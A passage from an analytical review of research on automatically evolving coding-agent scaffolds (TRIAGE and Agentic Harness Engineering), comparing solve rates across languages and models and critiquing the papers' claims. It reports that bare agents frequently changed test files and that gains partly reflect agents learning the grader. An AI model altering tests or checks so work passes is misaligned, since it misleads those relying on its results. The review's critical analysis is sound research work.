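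6. The third round brought no improvement, so TRIAGE kept the version from the second.

On the held-out tasks, this agent solved 87.1%, compared with 12.9% for the bare agent.

The hook only gives a reminder, because a strict requirement could trap an agent that has no way to run the test.

TRIAGE can confirm an edit even when most of its predicted fixes fail. For the first edit, the log lists one predicted fix that came true and four that did not, yet the verdict was "confirmed" because the overall score had risen. TRIAGE does subtract a penalty if a new version breaks tasks that the best earlier version had solved, and it returns the bare agent if no version matches that agent on the 20 search tasks. Yang and colleagues write that the reported gain therefore can't fall below zero, but this holds only for the search tasks. With DeepSeek on Python, the held-out score fell by 7.1 points.

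### Scores and recovered shares

The gains were large with Haiku 4.5 and moderate with DeepSeek:

| Language | Haiku: bare | mini-SWE-agent | Evolved | Recovered share | DeepSeek: bare | mini-SWE-agent | Evolved | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 12.9% | 61.9% | 87.1% | 0.66 | 34.3% | 60.0% | 65.7% | 0.82 |
| Java | 2.9% | 51.4% | 82.9% | 0.61 | 24.3% | 35.7% | 54.3% | 0.38 |
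| C | 30.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% | 0.87 | 38.3% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 1.00 |
| JavaScript | 31.5% | 68.5% | 75.9% | 0.83 | 38.9% | 46.3% | 59.3% | 0.36 |
| TypeScript | 34.6% | 65.4% | 86.5% | 0.59 | 44.2% | 65.4% | 63.5% | 1.10 |
| Rust | 11.1% | 31.5% | 72.2% | 0.33 | 18.5% | 44.4% | 35.2% | 1.55 |
| Go | 13.0% | 25.9% | 37.0% | 0.54 | 18.5% | 27.8% | 33.3% | 0.63 |
| Python | 75.0% | 72.6% | 73.2% | No gain | 73.2% | 71.4% | 66.1% | No gain |

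Yang and colleagues write that the evolved agent matched or beat mini-SWE-agent in 14 of the 24 combinations. Their full table shows 16, or 14 if Python is excluded. With Haiku, the evolved agent scored higher in all eight languages. With DeepSeek it won four, tied one and lost three, and with GPT-5 mini it won three and lost five.

The individual shares vary in reliability. If mini-SWE-agent's scores are about as noisy as the others, the standard error is about 0.1 for the 0.66 with Haiku on C++ and about 0.9 for the 1.55 with DeepSeek on Rust. The average recovered share over the seven languages other than Python is more reliable, at 0.63 with Haiku and 0.80 with DeepSeek.

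In those seven languages, Haiku's evolved agents averaged 75% and mini-SWE-agent averaged 54%. That lead of about 20 points is far too large to be noise, and no other system discussed so far has beaten a hand-built agent by as much on held-out tasks with the same model. DeepSeek's lead of 4.5 points is only about one and a half standard errors, so it may be noise.

A better hand-built agent would make the comparison a more demanding test. mini-SWE-agent uses the same general instructions for every language, but people have also adapted agents to particular languages, and Multi-SWE-bench includes some of them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test stronger hand-built scaffolds, which could raise the recovered shares.

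The bare agent scored about 2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the Python tasks with all three models, but with Haiku it solved only 2.9% of the Java tasks. How much a bare start handicaps an agent therefore depends on the language as well as the model.

GPT-5 mini gained little in any language. Over the seven languages other than Python, it averaged 29% in the bare agent, 32% in mini-SWE-agent and 30% in the evolved agents, and none of its gains was statistically significant. Since the hand-built agent hardly helped either, a poor search probably wasn't the only problem. But GPT-5 mini also wrote its own edits, which it may be bad at. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of the editing model only for DeepSeek on Go, where the evolved agent scored 33% to 36% whether a small open model, DeepSeek or Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the edits. Having Sonnet write the edits for GPT-5 mini would show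 whether the editing model matters more there.

### What the edits repaired

Yang and colleagues identify three common faults that the edits repaired: changing test files, submitting code that doesn't compile, and submitting without running the test that the fix should pass. They wrote automatic detectors for the first two and applied them to the bare agent's patches.

Across all models and languages, the evolved agent solved 256 held-out tasks more often than the bare agent did. In 81% of these cases, the bare agent had changed a test file. In another 7%, its patch had broken the test build in some other way, and in the remaining 12% the detectors found neither fault. With Haiku, the bare agent had changed a test file in 94% of cases.

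Adding a test along with a fix is normally good practice, but here it caused failures because of how the grader adds the hidden tests. A grader that first discarded the agent's changes to test files would avoid the conflict. Yang and colleagues accept that the absolute gains partly reflect what the agent learned about the grading. Haiku's 2.9% on Java probably understates how often the bare agent had found the right fix.

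One check that needs no new model calls would be to delete the test-file changes from the bare agent's saved patches and grade them again. If most of the corrected patches passed, a single sentence in the prompt would account for most of the gain.

The grading rules were the same for mini-SWE-agent, so they don't by themselves explain why the evolved agents beat it. Its SWE-bench prompt already forbids changes to tests. If Yang and colleagues used that prompt, Haiku may not have followed the rule, or TRIAGE's longer explanation may have worked better. Running the detectors on mini-SWE-agent's patches would help explain its lower scores.

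The paper also argues that the main fault differs by language, which would be a reason to run a separate search for each language. It reports that code that doesn't compile makes up 70% of the detected faults in C++, and test-file changes at most 10%. Those figures are hard to reconcile with Haiku's C++ search, where test-file changes caused 16 of the 18 diagnosed failures. The build detector fires whenever the hidden tests fail to build, and a changed test file can also cause that, so the 70% may include many test-file conflicts.

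Across the 24 combinations, the gain tracks the bare agent's rate of detected faults fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.81. Python had the lowest fault rate of any language, at 5.6%. GPT-5 mini also made few of these mistakes, and no rule about test files was ever added to its memory. However, Yang and colleagues noticed that Python and GPT-5 mini gained little only after they had the results. Their explanation fits the data, but testing it would require predicting the gains for new languages or models from the fault rates. Each combination also had only one search, so a second search could produce different edits and scores.

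Yang and colleagues found no recovered task in which the evolved agent made a repair that the model couldn't make in the bare agent. On their account, the scaffold helped the model avoid spoiling fixes it could already write. They limit this claim to the faults they could detect, so it doesn't cover the 12% of cases with neither fault.

Another experiment suggests that TRIAGE is better at adding familiar habits than at learning new facts. The researchers planted an obstacle that made the failing test stop with an error message naming the remedy. The search never wrote that remedy into the evolved agents, and instead gave them the usual advice about checking their work. The score fell from 78.3% to 76.1% in one condition and from 76.1% to 71.7% in another, where the agent saw the error text more directly.

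TRIAGE also wrote almost no tools, although every search began with just a shell. When Yang and colleagues supplied a tool for finding duplicated code, the evolved agent solved 9.3% of a separate group of tasks, compared with 22.2% when evolution started without the tool. These scores are noisy, but they don't suggest that a lack of tools limited the agent. TRIAGE's gains came mainly from written instructions and reminders, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's most valuable change on SWE-bench was a better editor.

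### Ten general rules

To see how much of the gain depended on the language, Yang and colleagues condensed the memories from all the languages into ten rules that name no commands or file paths. Three mainly concern how the benchmark collects or grades patches: leaving test files alone, not moving files, and staging new files so that the patch includes them. The others include keeping the patch small, checking that the code builds, and running the failing test before submitting.

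The researchers added these rules to the bare agent's memory and ran it with DeepSeek. They report the share of each evolved agent's gain that the rules kept, which allows an estimate of the scores:

| Language | Bare agent | With ten rules (estimate) | Evolved for the language | mini-SWE-agent | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 38.9% | 62% | 59.3% | 46.3% | 113% |
| Go | 18.5% | 35% | 33.3% | 27.8% | 108% |
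| Java | 24.3% | 45% | 54.3% | 35.7% | 68% |
| C++ | 34.3% | 55% | 65.7% | 60.0% | 65% |
| TypeScript | 44.2% | 53% | 63.5% | 65.4% | 48% |

Averaged over these five languages, the bare agent with ten one-sentence rules scored about 50%, and the hand-built mini-SWE-agent scored 47%. The rules were enough to bring the bare agent level with mini-SWE-agent, and someone who knew how the grader worked could have written most of them without a search.

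In Java, C++ and TypeScript, the agents evolved for each language seem to have improved further because of instructions about that language's build tools and tests. The percentages in the last column are very rough, though. The full TypeScript gain of 19 points has a standard error of almost 9, so the 48% could easily be much higher or lower.

The text of the evolved agents shows a similar split. With Haiku, the agents for any two languages had an average overlap of 55% in their general ideas but only 12% in the specific commands, paths and file conventions they named, where overlap is the share of all items in either agent that appear in both. For example, the C++ agent has instructions to build with `make` and test with `ctest`, while the Go agent uses `go build` and `go vet`.

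Yang and colleagues also moved evolved agents, unchanged, between five languages. The transferred agent beat the bare one in 18 of 20 pairings and on average achieved 63% of the gain from a search in the target language.

The worst result was the JavaScript agent's score on TypeScript, minus 230% of that gain. This works out at about 0% of tasks solved, compared with 44% for the bare agent. Yang and colleagues blame a missing type check. TypeScript's test tools often skip type checking, so a patch can pass the tests the agent runs and still fail to compile in the grader. But the bare agent had no instruction to check types either. A solve rate of about zero looks more like the result of a technical fault that spoiled every patch, such as a submission command that didn't work in those repositories.

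### Agentic Harness Engineering

TRIAGE builds on *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the practice of attaching a testable prediction to every edit. The earlier system's bare agent also had only a shell, with no hooks, memory or sub-agents, but the search could edit seven kinds of component, compared with four in TRIAGE.

Lin and colleagues ran ten rounds with GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out on the command line:

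| Agent | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|
| OpenCode (hand-built) | 47.2% |
| Terminus-2 (hand-built) | 62.9% |
| Bare agent | 69.7% |
| Codex (hand-built) | 71.9% |
| Evolved agent | 77.0% |

The bare agent already beat two of the three hand-built agents. Using Codex, the best of them, the recovered share is:

(71.9 − 69.7) / (77.0 − 69.7) = 0.30

With Terminus-2 it would be −0.93. On these figures, recovery can explain little of the 7.3-point gain, but the gain itself is uncertain. It is 13 more successes in 178 runs, about one and a half standard errors if the runs are independent, and it comes from the best of ten rounds on the same 89 tasks.

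The search used public material on coding agents as well as its own failures. During the first round, a separate agent had up to an hour to read this material and write a few reusable skills from it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from existing human designs, even though the starting agent contained none of them.

On SWE-bench Verified, the evolved agent solved 75.6% of the 500 tasks and the bare agent 75.2%, a difference of two tasks, but the evolved agent used 12% fewer tokens. On Terminal-Bench, adding only the evolved memory to the bare agent gave a score of 75.3%, compared with 73.0% for only the new tools and 71.9% for only the code that monitors the agent's steps. Adding only the new system prompt lowered the score to 67.4%. The evolved memory is a short list of lessons and, like TRIAGE's ten rules, it accounted for much of the gain.

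*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) repeated the search from the same bare agent without the skills from public material, using three models and a corrected version of Terminal-Bench. The bare and evolved agents both averaged 63.2% when tested on tasks not used in the search. The test had only 34 tasks, so it could have missed a gain of a few points.

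Wang and colleagues also asked whether the same computation would be better used for more attempts. On the full benchmark, with no access to the hidden tests, the bare agent averaged 68.2% and the evolved agent 67.4%. Giving the bare agent five attempts and letting the model choose among them raised its score to 72.3%.

Yang and colleagues consider the lack of such a comparison the most important gap in their study. However, extra attempts probably couldn't match TRIAGE's largest gains. With a 2.9% success rate per attempt, ten independent tries at each Java task would solve at most about 25% of the tasks, even if a correct attempt were always picked when there was one. Haiku's evolved agent solved 82.9% with one try per task.

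For stronger models, there may be little left to repair. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran Agentic Harness Engineering with Claude Opus 4.8 on 48 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the score did not improve. On the same tasks, a different search method raised the score of a much weaker Qwen model by 33 points. They attributed 6% of that gain to extra computation and found no sign of overfitting in the rest. The example they print from the evolved agent is a safeguard for replies whose commands the scaffold could not read, so this search had also repaired a basic fault.
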